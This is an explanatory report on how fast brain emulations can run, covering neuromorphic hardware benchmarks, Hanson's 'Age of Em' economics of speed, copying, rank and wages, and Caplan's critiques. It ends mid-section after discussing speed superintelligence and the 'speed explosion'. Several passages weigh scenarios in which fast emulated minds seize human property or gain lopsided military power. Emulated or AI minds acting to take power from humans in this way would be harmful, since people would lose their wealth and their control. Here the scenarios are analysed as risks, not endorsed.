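A bigger capacitor holds more charge, so it takes longer to drain, while a higher conductance lets the charge out faster. Neuron models often use a time constant of about 20 milliseconds. A circuit with a time constant of 20 microseconds completes the same rise and fall a thousand times faster. *Verification and Design Methods for the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic Hardware System* (2020) confirms that the system's engineers chose components with shorter time constants than a neuron's.

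By the same formula, slowing a chip from k = 1,000 to k = 1 would require capacitors a thousand times larger, which would take up far more of the chip, or a leak a thousand times weaker, which would reduce precision. The high speed is an advantage for laboratory work. *Versatile emulation of spiking neural networks on an accelerated neuromorphic substrate* (Billaudelle, Stradmann and colleagues, 2019) reported the first experiments on the second-generation chip, which emulates a day of neural activity in 86 seconds.

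The table's k = 10,000 is not fairly comparable with the rest of the benchmark. A first-generation wafer has only about a seventh of the synapses that the cortical patch needs. The team that ran the patch on it had to shrink the network, change how the synapses worked and join several neuron circuits so that each simulated neuron could receive enough inputs. Senk and colleagues therefore leave the result out of their main comparison.

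### Whole fly brains

The adult fruit fly's brain is the largest anyone has simulated from a complete wiring map. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), a review of brain models, calls the simulation "a genuine whole-brain spiking model", though one with highly simplified neurons. In the model, every signal takes 1.8 milliseconds to arrive, and the connections never change.

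An ordinary processor takes at least 4.4 seconds to simulate one second of this fly's brain activity. Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, spread the simulation over 12 of Intel's neuromorphic chips. When they stimulated about 20 sugar-sensing neurons, it ran at k = 19. With one-millisecond steps it ran at k = 81, but this shortcut changes the model because they had to lengthen the 1.8-millisecond delay to two milliseconds.

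Only 0.3% of the neurons were active in the sugar test. To test a busier brain, the team made every neuron fire at a set rate. When the neurons fired five times a second, the simulation, again using 0.1-millisecond steps, barely kept pace with a living fly. At 40 times a second, it slowed to k = 0.17, more than a hundred times slower than in the sugar test. The software on the ordinary processor slowed far less. It took about 10 seconds to simulate each second of activity at the lowest firing rate and 14 at the highest.

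An emulated person's top speed on hardware like this would therefore fall whenever the brain became more active. If the operator ran the emulation as fast as possible, the person would not notice these slowdowns from the inside, but anyone waiting for an answer might. To keep the speed steady, the operator would have to set it low enough for the hardware to keep up during the brain's busiest moments.

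*FPGAFly* (Ye, 2026) simulates a fly's brain and nerve cord (its equivalent of a spinal cord) on one cheap reprogrammable chip. With images of handwritten digits as input, simulating 100 milliseconds of activity took 87 milliseconds on average (k = 1.15) and 93 milliseconds in the slowest of 2,000 runs. An all-white image produced so much activity that the speed dropped to k = 0.92. Even with a normal image, about 8% of the steps took longer than the 0.1 milliseconds they simulated, so the simulation runs in mean real time by Rhodes and colleagues' distinction. Ye lists shortening the slow steps as future work for controlling robots.

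### Mouse cortex and human-sized networks

In 2025, a Japanese and American team simulated a mouse's entire cortex on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. Anton Arkhipov, one of the team's leaders, told GeekWire that each simulated neuron consists of hundreds of interacting compartments and that simulating one second of activity took no more than 32 seconds. He added that simulations this detailed are often thousands of times slower than real time, even when much smaller. The model still simplifies the neurons' branches. The website of Neulite, the simulation program, describes the neurons as "perisomatic", which means that only the area around the cell body has the full set of ion channels.

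At k = 1/32, a twitch that takes a mouse a tenth of a second would take more than three seconds in the simulation. *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (University of Electro-Communications, 2025) compares the result to "watching biology in real time", which is wrong if taken literally.

*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu and colleagues, 2022) reports the fastest measured simulation of a human-sized network, with 86 billion point neurons running on 14,012 graphics chips. Simulating one second of activity took 65 seconds when the neurons fired seven times a second on average. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) reports that the same platform took 79 seconds at 15 firings a second and 119 seconds at 30. In 2005, Izhikevich's network of 100 billion neurons took 50 days to simulate one second. The 2022 simulation was more than 60,000 times faster, mostly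 because it ran on a far larger machine.

Feng and colleagues simulated twice as many synapses on LineShine in 2026. Their calculation took about 2,900 seconds, but they do not say how much brain activity it covered, so the run rate cannot be calculated. RIKEN, the Japanese institute that helped develop Fugaku, also reports a simulation of 45 billion neurons without giving its speed. Both emphasise how well their software scales to larger networks and machines, which does not show how fast it runs.

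### Why large and detailed models are slower

Lu and colleagues' network has about a million times as many neurons as the cortical patch, and the fastest digital simulation of it runs 1,300 times slower. Feng and colleagues' results suggest that large brains are not inherently slow to simulate. When they expanded the machine from 144 nodes to 18,432 and enlarged the network with it, the time spent calculating stayed almost constant, and the simulation lost only 9% of its efficiency.

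Speed depends more directly on how much work each chip has to do. In the 2023 benchmark, one graphics chip handled 77,000 neurons, while each of Lu and colleagues' chips handled about six million. At 77,000 neurons per chip, a human-sized network would need 1.1 million chips, and communication between them would then limit the speed.

The level of detail in a simulation can affect its speed even more than the number of neurons does. Feng and colleagues report that the mouse simulation used 145,728 of Fugaku's nodes. Each node handled about 60 neurons, little more than one per processor core. Even so, the simulation ran only twice as fast as Lu and colleagues' network, which had nearly 10,000 times as many neurons. The machines and programs differ too much for an exact comparison, but the result is a reason for caution about Hanson's million-fold speed-up, which assumes that every neuron has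 its own circuitry. The mouse simulation's neurons had hundreds of compartments each, and it did not reach k = 1 even with nearly a whole processor core per neuron.

### How far these models are from a mind

None of these speeds is the speed of an emulated person. Zanichelli and colleagues rated existing brain models from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions, and none scored highly on all of them. They call a model "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the animal's neurons. The mouse cortex simulation has only about nine million of the mouse's 70 million neurons. The human-sized networks have enough neurons, but they do not correspond to actual cells. Feng and colleagues, for example, used brain scans to estimate how many neurons belong in each small block of tissue and how strongly the blocks connect. Their program then generated the individual synapses at random.

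Lu and colleagues' platform comes closer to simulating a particular brain, because its developers adjusted the model to match scans. *Digital Twin Brain* reports a correlation of more than 0.65 between the activity of the model and its biological counterpart in a visual task. This is a meaningful test, but scans average over huge numbers of neurons, so a model could pass it without containing any of the person's memories.

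The cortical benchmark has a similar weakness. According to Senk and colleagues, its usual measures of accuracy don't change if every synapse of a given type is set to the average strength. Some programs take advantage of this, and the INC-3000 regenerated its connections from random seeds instead of storing them. But most neuroscientists think that memories depend on the strengths of particular synapses. If they are right, a simulation could pass the benchmark without preserving any of a person's memories.

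Nobody knows how exact an emulation would have to be. Ye compressed the data describing each neuron so that the fly would fit on the chip. The compressed fly classified all 10,000 test images exactly as the uncompressed version did, and its overall activity was nearly identical, but only 42% of the individual spikes matched. Small rounding differences had grown until neurons in the two versions fired at different times. That may be harmless, since real brains are noisy too, but a digit-recognition test can't show whether a person would survive the same compression.

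Most of the missing features would slow the simulations. Learning requires the computer to store and update each synapse, and Senk and colleagues expect it to lengthen running times even for the small cortical patch. Arkhipov says that the mouse model also lacks the chemicals that adjust how whole regions of the brain behave. But chips and software are still improving quickly, and the benchmark became thousands of times faster between 2014 and 2023. Both the missing features and this progress matter when judging the 2026 memo's estimate that a human emulation could reach k = 5 on 20,000 graphics chips. That speed is about 300 times faster than any yet measured for a network of that size.

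## What would speed cost, and what would it do to work and rank?

If emulations were cheap enough to use widely, somebody would have to choose a speed for each one. Most of the writing on that choice is by Hanson. In a talk on *The Age of Em*, he says he assumes competitive markets with little regulation, and minds that people can copy, erase, speed up and slow down but not edit. He deduces his predictions from these assumptions using supply and demand, and no emulation exists to test them on.

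### The price of a faster mind

An emulation needs processors to calculate each step and memory to hold the state of its brain. AI Impacts gives the example of two ems, Anna and Ben. If Anna runs twice as fast as Ben, she needs about twice as much computing power, but her brain takes up no more memory than his. Running one emulation for an hour of wall-clock time therefore costs roughly

cost = a·k + m,

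where a is the price of an hour's computing at k = 1 and m is the price of an hour's memory. The computing price includes energy and cooling, on which *The Age of Em* expects ems to spend about as much as on renting the hardware.

Dividing by k gives the cost of an hour as the em experiences it:

cost per subjective hour = a + m/k.

When memory is cheap, a subjective hour costs almost exactly *a* at any speed. A thousand subjective hours cost about the same whether they take a thousand wall-clock hours or one.

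The computing cost rises in proportion to speed because the brain works in parallel. An engineer can double the speed by using twice as many processors and giving each one half as many neurons. Running the same processors at a higher clock rate would cost more, because it usually needs a higher voltage, which raises the energy used per operation. In *Scales*, Hanson uses "top cheap" speed to mean the highest speed at which cost is still nearly proportional, and he puts it at around a million times human speed. Beyond it, each extra 1% of speed adds more than 1% to the cost, which climbs steeply as speed approaches some physical maximum, perhaps a billion times human speed. On today's networks, communication would make cost rise faster than speed at far lower speeds.

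Ems would be prohibitively expensive at today's prices. The 2026 memo's hypothetical machine ran a human brain at k = 5 on 20,000 graphics chips. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, the machine costs $40,000 an hour and delivers five subjective hours, at $8,000 each. The price of a subjective hour would have to fall more than 300-fold before an em could compete with a worker who earns $25 an hour.

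### The slowest speed worth paying for

Slowing an emulation down saves money only while computing makes up most of the bill. The two costs are equal when a·k = m, which means

k = m/a.

Hanson calls this the "base" speed in *The Ghosts Of Em*. An em running at 100 times its base speed costs 101m an hour, and halving its speed cuts that to 51m, a saving of almost half. At the base speed, an em costs 2m an hour, and halving its speed saves a quarter. At a hundredth of the base speed, halving its speed saves only half of one percent.

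Katja Grace of AI Impacts estimated the ratio for Hanson in 2015 by comparing the cost of storing a brain's state with the cost of running it at human speed. The table gives her three estimates and what they would mean for the slowest ems. The last column assumes an em has been running at that speed since the universe began 13.8 billion years ago.

| Estimate | Slowest worthwhile speed (k) | Wall-clock time per subjective second | Subjective time since the universe began |
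|---|---|---|---|
| Low | One hundred-trillionth (10^-14) | 3.2 million years | 1.2 hours |
| Middle | One ten-billionth (10^-10) | 317 years | 1.4 years |
| High | One millionth (10^-6) | 11.6 days | 14,000 years |

AI Impacts mistakenly gives the last figure as a thousand years; a millionth of 13.8 billion years is about 14,000. The estimates differ by a factor of 100 million, so they are only a rough guide. Grace applies them to the future because the prices of computing and memory have fallen at similar rates. *The Ghosts Of Em* adds that the ratio has hardly changed in four decades.

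On a particular machine, slowing a mind down may stop saving money at a much higher speed. The memo's 20,000 chips were just enough to hold the brain in fast memory, so the owner would need all of them whether the mind ran at k = 5 or k = 0.05. Sharing the machine avoids this problem. A mind that ran at k = 5 for one day in every thousand and spent the other 999 on disk would average k = 0.005 and owe about a thousandth of the rent.

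### One fast worker or ten copies

An employer who wants ten times as much work can run one em at k = 10 or ten copies of it at k = 1:

one fast worker = 10a + m,

ten copies = 10a + 10m.

Running ten copies of a mind at ordinary speed takes the same computing as running one at ten times that speed, but ten times the memory. *The Temporal Singularity* (Spigler, 2018) describes the same trade-off for artificial minds in general. If one mind needs 10^16 operations a second, a computer that performs 10^18 can run 100 minds at ordinary speed or ten at ten times that speed.

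At Grace's middle estimate of storage costs, the nine extra memories would add less than a billionth to the bill, so the employer could ignore them. Extra memories would matter a great deal on the memo's machine, where one em at k = 5 needs 20,000 chips and five copies running simultaneously at k = 1 need 100,000.

If memory is cheap, the choice between one fast worker and many copies depends on the task. A fast worker is better when each step depends on the last, as in a long proof, or when one mind has to keep a whole design in view. *The Age of Em* suggests that a very fast individual might spend a subjective lifetime building one software system. Copies are better when the work divides into separate jobs. In his talk, Hanson describes a plumber who makes a thousand copies a day, each for one two-hour job. Only one copy continues to the next day, so the plumber remembers a life of leisure,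 although nearly all the hours lived were spent working.

Copies are also better when the work has to wait for events in the outside world. A driver at k = 10 doesn't deliver a truckload any sooner, and a scientist at that speed still has to wait for cells to grow. Spigler argues, though, that mathematics, computer science and philosophy need little from outside and could gain a lot from speed. Copies also age less. After a year, each of the ten copies is a year older, while the fast worker is ten years older but has ten years' experience in one mind.

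More workers do not produce proportionally more, because they duplicate effort and have to coordinate. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland make the rough assumption that going from 4,000 AI researchers to 200,000 multiplies useful labour by 50^0.3, or about 3.2. Making researchers 50 times faster avoids that penalty, but they still have to share a limited supply of computers for their experiments. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that a company whose researchers were all world-class, 50 times as numerous and 50 times as fast would improve its algorithms about 20 times as quickly.

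Greenblatt and Lifland argue for such a large gain from the opposite case, an AI company that has one week where its rival has a year, with a fifth of the staff and no outstanding researchers. Most people would expect it to achieve much less, and Greenblatt and Lifland guess a tenth as much at best. If slowing down does that much damage, speeding up ought to bring a comparable gain, unless human speed happens to be where extra speed stops helping. Researchers on a planet where everyone thought 50 times more slowly could suppose the same about their own speed, and they would be wrong. The argument is weakest on computing, because with a fixed supply of computers, speeding up may help much less than slowing down hurts, just as a farmer loses most of the crop with a hundredth of the usual water but gains little from a hundred times as much. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this applies to AI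 research, which has made progress with vastly different amounts of computing. All of these figures are intuitions.

Jeff Kaufman writes in *The Impact of Running People on Computers* (2013) that speed matters much less than copying, because thinking speed doesn't seem to be what limits people in coming up with good ideas. With saved copies, an employer could save someone at their creative best and run a copy from that state for an hour on each new problem. A researcher unsure whether a theory is true could assure one copy that it is and another that it isn't, and see what each works out. An experiment could use copies of the same person as both the treatment group and the control group. Kaufman traces most of these ideas to Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), which proposes saving workers' states regularly to find the moment of peak productivity.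 Shulman points out that the gains depend on emulations accepting the deletion of copies.

Hanson partly agrees with Kaufman. In *The Age of Em*, he lists the idea that fast ems would greatly speed up economic growth as one of the "growth myths". He expects growth to come mainly from factories that could produce workers as quickly as they produce machines. But Kaufman's remark about good ideas is too sweeping. A rival working at k = 50 gets about a year of thinking time every week, which is a clear advantage over someone who has only a week to solve the same problem.

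### What decides an em's speed

A subjective hour costs about the same at any speed, so employers have little reason to prefer fast or slow workers on price alone. Hanson looks for reasons to prefer one speed over another in the work itself.

Some jobs have a natural speed. An em that controls a machine needs to react about as fast as the machine's quickest parts can move, and reacting faster adds little. An em who serves human customers would run near human speed. Teammates would also want to run at matching speeds, though a slow em could move to faster hardware while meeting with a fast one.

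Other jobs benefit from speed itself. A project is worth rushing if a competitor is working on the same thing, or if the economy would otherwise change before it finished. Speed also helps in a negotiation, because the faster side has longer to think between offers. When two tasks have to fit together closely, one em at double speed can do both without meetings, although it may be less skilled at each and will lose time switching between them.

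Suppose an em works for 12 subjective hours a day at k = 1,000 and spends the other 12 sleeping and relaxing at the same speed. Each half takes 43 seconds of wall-clock time, so the job goes undone half the time. If the em rests at k = 8,000 instead, its rest takes about five seconds, and it is working 89% of the time. The extra speed costs almost nothing, because 12 subjective hours of rest need the same amount of computing at either speed. For this reason, *The Age of Em* expects leisure to run faster than work.

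Each em might profit from running faster, even if the speedup is wasteful for ems as a group. If both sides of a negotiation double their speed, neither gains an advantage, but both pay for faster hardware. *The Age of Em* lists "overly fast ems" among the likely failures of an em market.

### Distance and delay

Speed makes distance more of an obstacle to conversation. If two ems are a distance d apart, a remark and its reply take at least 2d/c to travel there and back, where c is the speed of light. To an em running at k, that feels like

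felt delay = k × 2d / c.

According to a calculation in *The Age of Em*, two ems at k = 1,000 must be within 15 kilometres of each other to keep the delay they feel within a reaction time of a tenth of a second.

| Distance apart | Delay at k = 1 | At k = 16 | At k = 1,000 | At k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 km | 0.0001 s | 0.002 s | 0.1 s | 1.7 minutes |
| 1,000 km | 0.007 s | 0.1 s | 6.7 s | 1.9 hours |
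| 10,000 km | 0.07 s | 1.1 s | 1.1 minutes | 19 hours |

London and New York are about 5,600 kilometres apart, so a signal takes at least 37 milliseconds to make the round trip. Two people at ordinary speed would hardly notice the delay, but to two ems at k = 1,000 it would feel like 37 seconds before every reply, even if the other answered at once. In optical fibre, where light travels about a third slower, the wait would feel like nearly a minute, so they would probably write to each other rather than talk.

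Hanson concludes that ems would crowd into a few very dense cities. The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, objects that people who live in virtual reality have little reason to live near anyone. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson replies that virtual meetings are a nearly perfect substitute for meeting in person, but only at close range, and that fast ems notice delays even across a city. His reply answers Caplan if most ems are fast, but at k = 16 an em could hold a normal conversation with anyone within about 1,000 kilometres.

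Hanson argues that a fast em's job would require talking to particular people, most of whom may be in the city. That is a reason not to live on cheap land far from the centre, even though millions of others would still be close enough to talk to.

### Why about a thousand times human speed

Hanson expects most ems to settle at a common speed. *Variations*, a later chapter of *The Age of Em*, puts it around 1,000 times human speed, within a range of 250 to 4,000. Communication delay sets the upper limit, since ems at 4,000 times human speed can talk comfortably only within about four kilometres, compared with 60 at 250 times. The first ems would run near human speed, but the faster standard would soon replace it. After that, typical speeds might slowly fall as cities grew wider.

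The lower limit on speed comes from how long a worker's skills stay useful. Hanson expects an em economy to double every month. At k = 1, an em would live through 12 doublings a year, and its job would change faster than the em could learn it. At k = 1,000, a month would feel like 83 years, most of the century-long career Hanson expects an em to have before its mind becomes too inflexible to compete. The world would then seem to change more slowly than it does for people now, who see the economy double about every 15 years.

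This lower limit depends on the monthly doubling, which Caplan calls Hanson's "single craziest claim" in his review on Econlib. Hanson argues first that existing 3D printers can print about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, a printer could copy itself in five weeks. He also argues that farming and industry each brought a huge jump in the growth rate, and that another jump of similar size would make the economy double somewhere between weekly and monthly. Caplan replies that real growth runs into hundreds of bottlenecks, including zoning laws and scarce natural resources. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the present growth rate.

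In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson answers that someone could have said the same before farming or industry, and that people eventually overcame those obstacles. Caplan replies on Econlib (2016) that monthly doubling would mean overcoming obstacles at an accelerating rate, because bigger and faster changes run into more of them. He puts the odds of monthly doubling at one in a million, even if ems exist. That is very confident for a judgement about an economy unlike any so far, but Hanson's evidence is thin, because he extrapolates from a printer to a whole economy and from only two past jumps to a trend.

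If Caplan is right and the economy takes at least seven and a half years to double, an em at k = 11 would already have 83 subjective years between doublings. Skills would then set a lower limit on speed near 11, and delay would set an upper limit near 1,000, so the typical speed could fall almost anywhere between them.

Hanson also predicts a set of standard speeds, each about eight times the one below it, because ems who work together need to run at the same speed. On a scale that started at human speed (k = 1), the speeds would be 1, 8, 64, 512, 4,096 and so on, reaching a million times human speed in about seven steps.

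### Fast bosses

Managers have more to gain from speed than most workers, because they spend their time coordinating other people. Hanson illustrates this with a company of 256 workers in teams of four. The teams need 64 line bosses, and above them an ordinary company would have 21 senior managers on three levels. One em at k = 21 could do all 21 senior jobs for the same computing cost. The company would then not have to pass messages up through three levels of senior management or settle disagreements about strategy among senior managers.

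Suppose this boss meets each of the 64 line bosses for half an hour a week. Each line boss moves to faster hardware for the meeting, which then takes 1.4 minutes of wall-clock time. All 64 meetings fit into an hour and a half, and the boss still has about 20 subjective weeks left before the next round of meetings.

The company could instead run everyone at k = 16, with 16 workers, four line bosses and one chief. They would do the same amount of work in the same time and need far less memory. This works unless the workers can't speed up, either because they are driving trucks or serving human customers, or because they already run at the highest speed that is cheap. Hanson's fast bosses therefore make most sense when they manage work whose pace depends on the outside world.

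He expects the arrangement to concentrate power. A single fast boss could afford to own a large part of the firm. Subordinates might have to let the boss read their emotions directly from their hardware, while the boss's own stayed hidden.

### Slow retirees

In Hanson's scenario, ems retire when younger minds outcompete them, and slowing down makes retirement cheap. He says in his talk on *The Age of Em* that an em who retires at 1% of its working speed costs 1% as much to run.

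A retiree can live on quite modest savings by slowing down until the interest covers the cost of running. A subjective hour costs about the same at any speed, so savings that pay for one subjective year at k = 1,000 also pay for one at k = 1. Slowing down helps because interest accumulates in wall-clock time, so a slower retiree earns more of it per subjective year. Suppose a retiree has saved enough to pay for one subjective year, and investments grow as fast as the economy. If the economy doubles every 15 years, the interest will pay for running at about k = 1/22 indefinitely. If it doubles every month, the interest will pay for k = 8.

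The danger of running slowly is that more of the world's history passes in each subjective year. Hanson expects the em era to last only a year or two of wall-clock time before something else replaces it, though he doesn't claim to know what. *The Age of Em* points out that an em at a millionth of human speed would experience only about a minute of a two-year era. Retirees would also have to trust whoever ran their hardware. Hanson compares them to nursing home residents whose families rarely check on them.

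In *The Ghosts Of Em*, he likens slow retirees to the ghosts of folklore. They are all around, and a working em could talk to one with some trouble, but they are slow to answer, set in their ways and of little use as allies. Workers who ran short of money could end up among them. Between the fastest cheap speed and Grace's middle estimate of the slowest, k falls by a factor of ten million billion, and an em could keep cutting its costs all the way down. Below that, slowing further saves almost nothing, and an em that still can't pay faces erasure. (Whether it is fair to slow people down because they are poor is a separate question.)

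### Speed as rank

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson predicts that speed would become a mark of social class, because fast ems would tend to be the bosses and their hardware would be worth more. They would also hear news first, pick up fashions first and coordinate more easily against slower rivals. Slow speed would remind people of retirees, the poor and biological humans. Since speeds would cluster at a few standard values, the classes would be distinct, and anyone could tell which one an em belonged to.

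Slowing down would not always lower an em's rank. An em that slowed down for an afternoon would probably keep its rank, much as a city dweller does on a trip to the country. Some slow ems might win respect for taking a long view, and a few might manage investments meant to pay off far in the future.

Elections might weight votes by speed. If each em had one vote, anyone could gain votes by making copies. *The Age of Em* considers speed-weighted voting more workable, though it would require intrusive monitoring. Under that rule, one em at k = 10 would have as many votes as ten copies at k = 1, and would cost as much to run.

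All of this assumes that ems care about status as people do. Caplan doubts it. He expects employers to copy the most "robot-like" people they can find, humble workaholics who serve without complaint, and to own the copies as slaves. Such workers would not form classes or compete for rank. Caplan at first thought this would make at least 90% of Hanson's details wrong, but he lowered that to 80% after checking claims from a few pages.

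Hanson replies in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots, and none of the dozens of productivity studies he used suggests they should be. By his own count, Caplan disputed 63% of the claims he could judge, and would have disputed only 31% without the assumption about robot-like workers. Hanson has the better evidence about workers today. But those workers can quit, and nobody has studied what kind of person an employer would pick if it could copy one worker a million times and own every copy.

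### Wages, and the humans who remain

Copying also drives down pay, as Hanson (1994) predicted in *If Uploads Come First*, though he expected total wealth to rise. If an em's work sells for more per subjective hour than the a + m/k it costs to run, somebody can profit by making another copy. Each new copy adds to the supply of labour, which lowers wages until they are barely above the cost of the hardware. *The Age of Em* expects nearly all wages to end up within about a factor of four of that cost, once employers have a thousand different people to copy and a thousand useful adjustments to their minds. *Variations* adds that wages fall as computers get cheaper.

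Running faster does not lift an em out of poverty. An em at k = 1,000 earns a thousand times as much per calendar day as the same em at k = 1, but its living costs are also a thousand times higher, so the two are equally poor for each hour they experience.

Human workers would lose their jobs for the same reason. Even an em at k = 1 could replace them if it cost less per hour than a person needs for food and housing. Hanson says in his talk that all humans would have to retire at once. Humans would own everything at first, so in *The Age of Em* he expects their total wealth to rise fast even as their share of the world's wealth shrinks. People who own little besides their ability to work would starve unless they had arranged insurance or sharing beforehand. Hanson recommends such arrangements, but notes that past societies have only sometimes made them.

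Caplan thinks Hanson is wrong to describe these humans as "marginalized". On Econlib (2016), he asks whether anyone should pity the main shareholders of General Motors because they don't assemble the cars themselves. Hanson answers that he was using the words of people who object to humans no longer being at the centre of events. Caplan's comparison works for people who own shares, but many people own none.

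Caplan is much more pessimistic than Hanson about how ems would be treated. Hanson argues that slavery would bring owners little profit, since a free worker on subsistence pay costs about as much as a slave. He also argues that threats of pain motivate people only in routine physical work. Caplan replies that the research behind this covers workers who are free to leave. Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't leave, and they did complex work quickly in fear of execution. Caplan adds that harsh punishment often backfires because masters can't tell who is slacking, but that employers could precisely compare an em's output with that of its copies. His objection is serious, and Hanson's evidence doesn't settle it, because it too comes mostly from people who can resign.

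Retired humans might not keep their wealth, either. Workers today don't rob pensioners because everyone depends on the same laws and banks, and Hanson hopes ems would leave human wealth alone for the same reason. Caplan objects that this peace would have to last for a very long time as ems experience it. He calculates on Econlib that if each generation of ems has a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance in a single human year is about 40%. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson doesn't dispute the figure and replies only that he offered "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee.

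Caplan's 40% requires about 100 generations of ems in one human year. At k = 1,000, with 25 years to a generation, there would be 40, and the risk would be 18%. If a generation lasted as long as an em's century-long career, there would be ten, and the risk would be 5%. If the typical em ran at k = 10, with 25-year generations, less than half a generation would pass in a human year, and the risk would be about 0.2%. All these figures rest on an assumed risk of 0.5% per generation. They also assume that each generation faces the same risk, although a long peace might make later generations less likely to break it.

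## Would faster minds make conflict more likely or more one-sided?

Faster minds would have a large advantage in contests fought with software, negotiation and new designs, but a much smaller one in contests that depend on moving or building things. It is harder to say whether they would fight more often. Caplan estimates the risk to human property by assuming that ems would cause trouble as often per generation as people might, no matter how little calendar time an em generation takes.

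### More thinking before the deadline

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a mind that can do what a human mind can, but much faster, a "speed superintelligence". His simplest example is an emulation on fast hardware, described in a passage of *Superintelligence* (2014) that Milan quotes in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024). At k = 10,000, the emulation could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At k = 1,000,000, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

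A faster mind can win a contest without being cleverer than a person. Sandberg (2018) points out in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* that the order of events often matters, for example when somebody invents a weapon before a defence against it exists. If a design takes three years of pure thought, a team at k = 1,000 finishes it in 26 hours. Adding more people can't always make up the difference. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet, where one person at ten times the speed finds it ten times faster, while ten people searching separately are only a bit faster than one.

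Faster thinking could also prevent a war. Sandberg notes that a missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, just long enough for a telephone call between leaders, but only five minutes between Islamabad and Delhi. For officials at k = 1,000, those five minutes would feel like three and a half days, enough time to check whether an attack warning was false and argue about how to respond.

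But this works only if the threat is slow. Financial markets are a less reassuring example because the rivals there are fast too. Sandberg cites claims that a one-millisecond advantage is worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more to a trading firm. In 2013, the Israeli military posted a tweet recalling the Yom Kippur War 40 years earlier, and oil prices jumped. Traders who stopped to check the tweet would have been too late, and once the price was moving, it no longer made sense to act only on whether the news was true. Fast minds guarding computer networks against equally fast attackers could face the same pressure to respond before they were sure.

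### The speed explosion

A lead in speed would matter even more if fast minds could use it to become faster still. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls this a "speed explosion" and quotes a short version of the argument that Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 1996. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years while humans design the computers. Minds that run on computers then take over the work, and each doubling still takes two years of their subjective time. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on:

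2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years.

An infinite number of doublings would fit into four years. If the designers started at k = 1, they would reach k = 1,024 a day and a half before the four years ended, and about k = 1,000,000 two minutes before the end.

Chalmers credits the argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, but the equations in Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, describe the total capacity of a research community, which can grow by adding machines as well as by making them faster. Let c be the size of the computer science community, humans and machines together, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power a dollar buys, and R the rate of spending on machine researchers. Then

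dc/dt = R·x and d(ln x)/dt = A·c.

In the first equation, money adds researchers, and adds more of them when computing is cheap. In the second, computing gets cheaper faster when there are more researchers. Solomonoff sets A at 0.1733, so that a community of the original size doubles x every four years. Because each effect strengthens the other, c becomes infinite in finite time. This takes 4.6 years if a year's spending at the starting price would buy the equivalent of the whole human community (R = 1), 11 years at a tenth of that spending, and 21.5 years at a hundredth. Solomonoff warns that such infinities usually mean the equations have stopped being valid. For the 11-year case, he predicts only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold.

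Physical limits rule out infinite speed, but Chalmers thinks they allow minds far faster than ours. Sandberg estimates that today's computers switch about 100,000 times more slowly than ordinary matter allows, which leaves room for about 17 doublings in speed. Heat and communication delays would probably limit an emulation to speeds well below that.

Physical work and testing are a bigger problem for the argument. Suppose thinking took only 18 months of the original two years, and building equipment and waiting for test results took the other six. Faster designers would shorten only the 18 months of thinking.

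| Doublings | Run rate (k) | Time taken if design is all thinking | Time taken if each doubling also needs six months of building and testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2 | 4 | 3 years | 3.25 years |
| 5 | 32 | 3.9 years | 5.4 years |
| 10 | 1,024 | 4 years, less a day and a half | 8 years |
| 20 | About 1,000,000 | 4 years, less two minutes | 13 years |

In the last column, speed ends up doubling about every six months, which is four times the original pace, but the pace then levels off. Robots might shorten the building work, but the pace will still level off as long as some of that work takes a fixed time.

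The argument also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thought. If each doubling took twice as much thought as the last, the designers' extra speed would exactly cancel the extra work, and each doubling would still take two years. Solomonoff observes that computing got this far only through radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and that we can only take it on faith that more will be discovered.

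The history of chips can't settle this, because the engineers' computers became faster but the engineers did not. *Sustained Strong Recursion* asks how much progress would slow if Intel's engineers had to work on computers from 1998. It rejects the idea that they would add transistors only as fast as the industry did in 1998, which suggests that the pace doesn't depend mainly on the speed of their tools.

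Hanson (1996) objected to the argument in a mailing-list post, *Re: extropians-digest*, saying that computer power is not the same as smartness and that the doublings needed a more detailed argument. In *Re: Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1998) agreed that endless doubling was unjustified and described the argument as an illustration of feedback. But he thought it was pessimistic because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any increase in intelligence.

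A speed explosion is distinct from the "intelligence explosion" that the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965, in which each machine designs a more intelligent one. Chalmers points out that either could happen without the other. The intelligence explosion depends on smarter designers being proportionately better at designing minds, and it would level off if a 10% gain in one generation led to 5% in the next and 2.5% in the one after. Emulation leads more naturally to speed, because beyond a certain point, copying a brain more accurately does not make the copy more intelligent. Fast emulations might still invent a smarter kind of AI sooner than people would.

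How one-sided a race would be depends heavily on how long building and testing take. Suppose one state starts six months after its rival. If each doubling of speed requires only thinking, the late starter is just reaching k = 8 when the leader passes k = 1,000. If each doubling also requires six months of building and testing, the late starter stays at about half the leader's speed.

Economic growth could widen a lead in the same way. Shulman warns in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that if economies double every few weeks, one country with a growth advantage could quickly gain most of the world's economic and military power. At present, an economy that is six months ahead of an otherwise identical rival is about 2% larger. If both doubled every month, as Hanson expects, the leading economy would be 64 times as large as its rival. Caplan's doubts about monthly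 doubling are therefore also reasons to doubt this danger.

### Eight hundred upheavals

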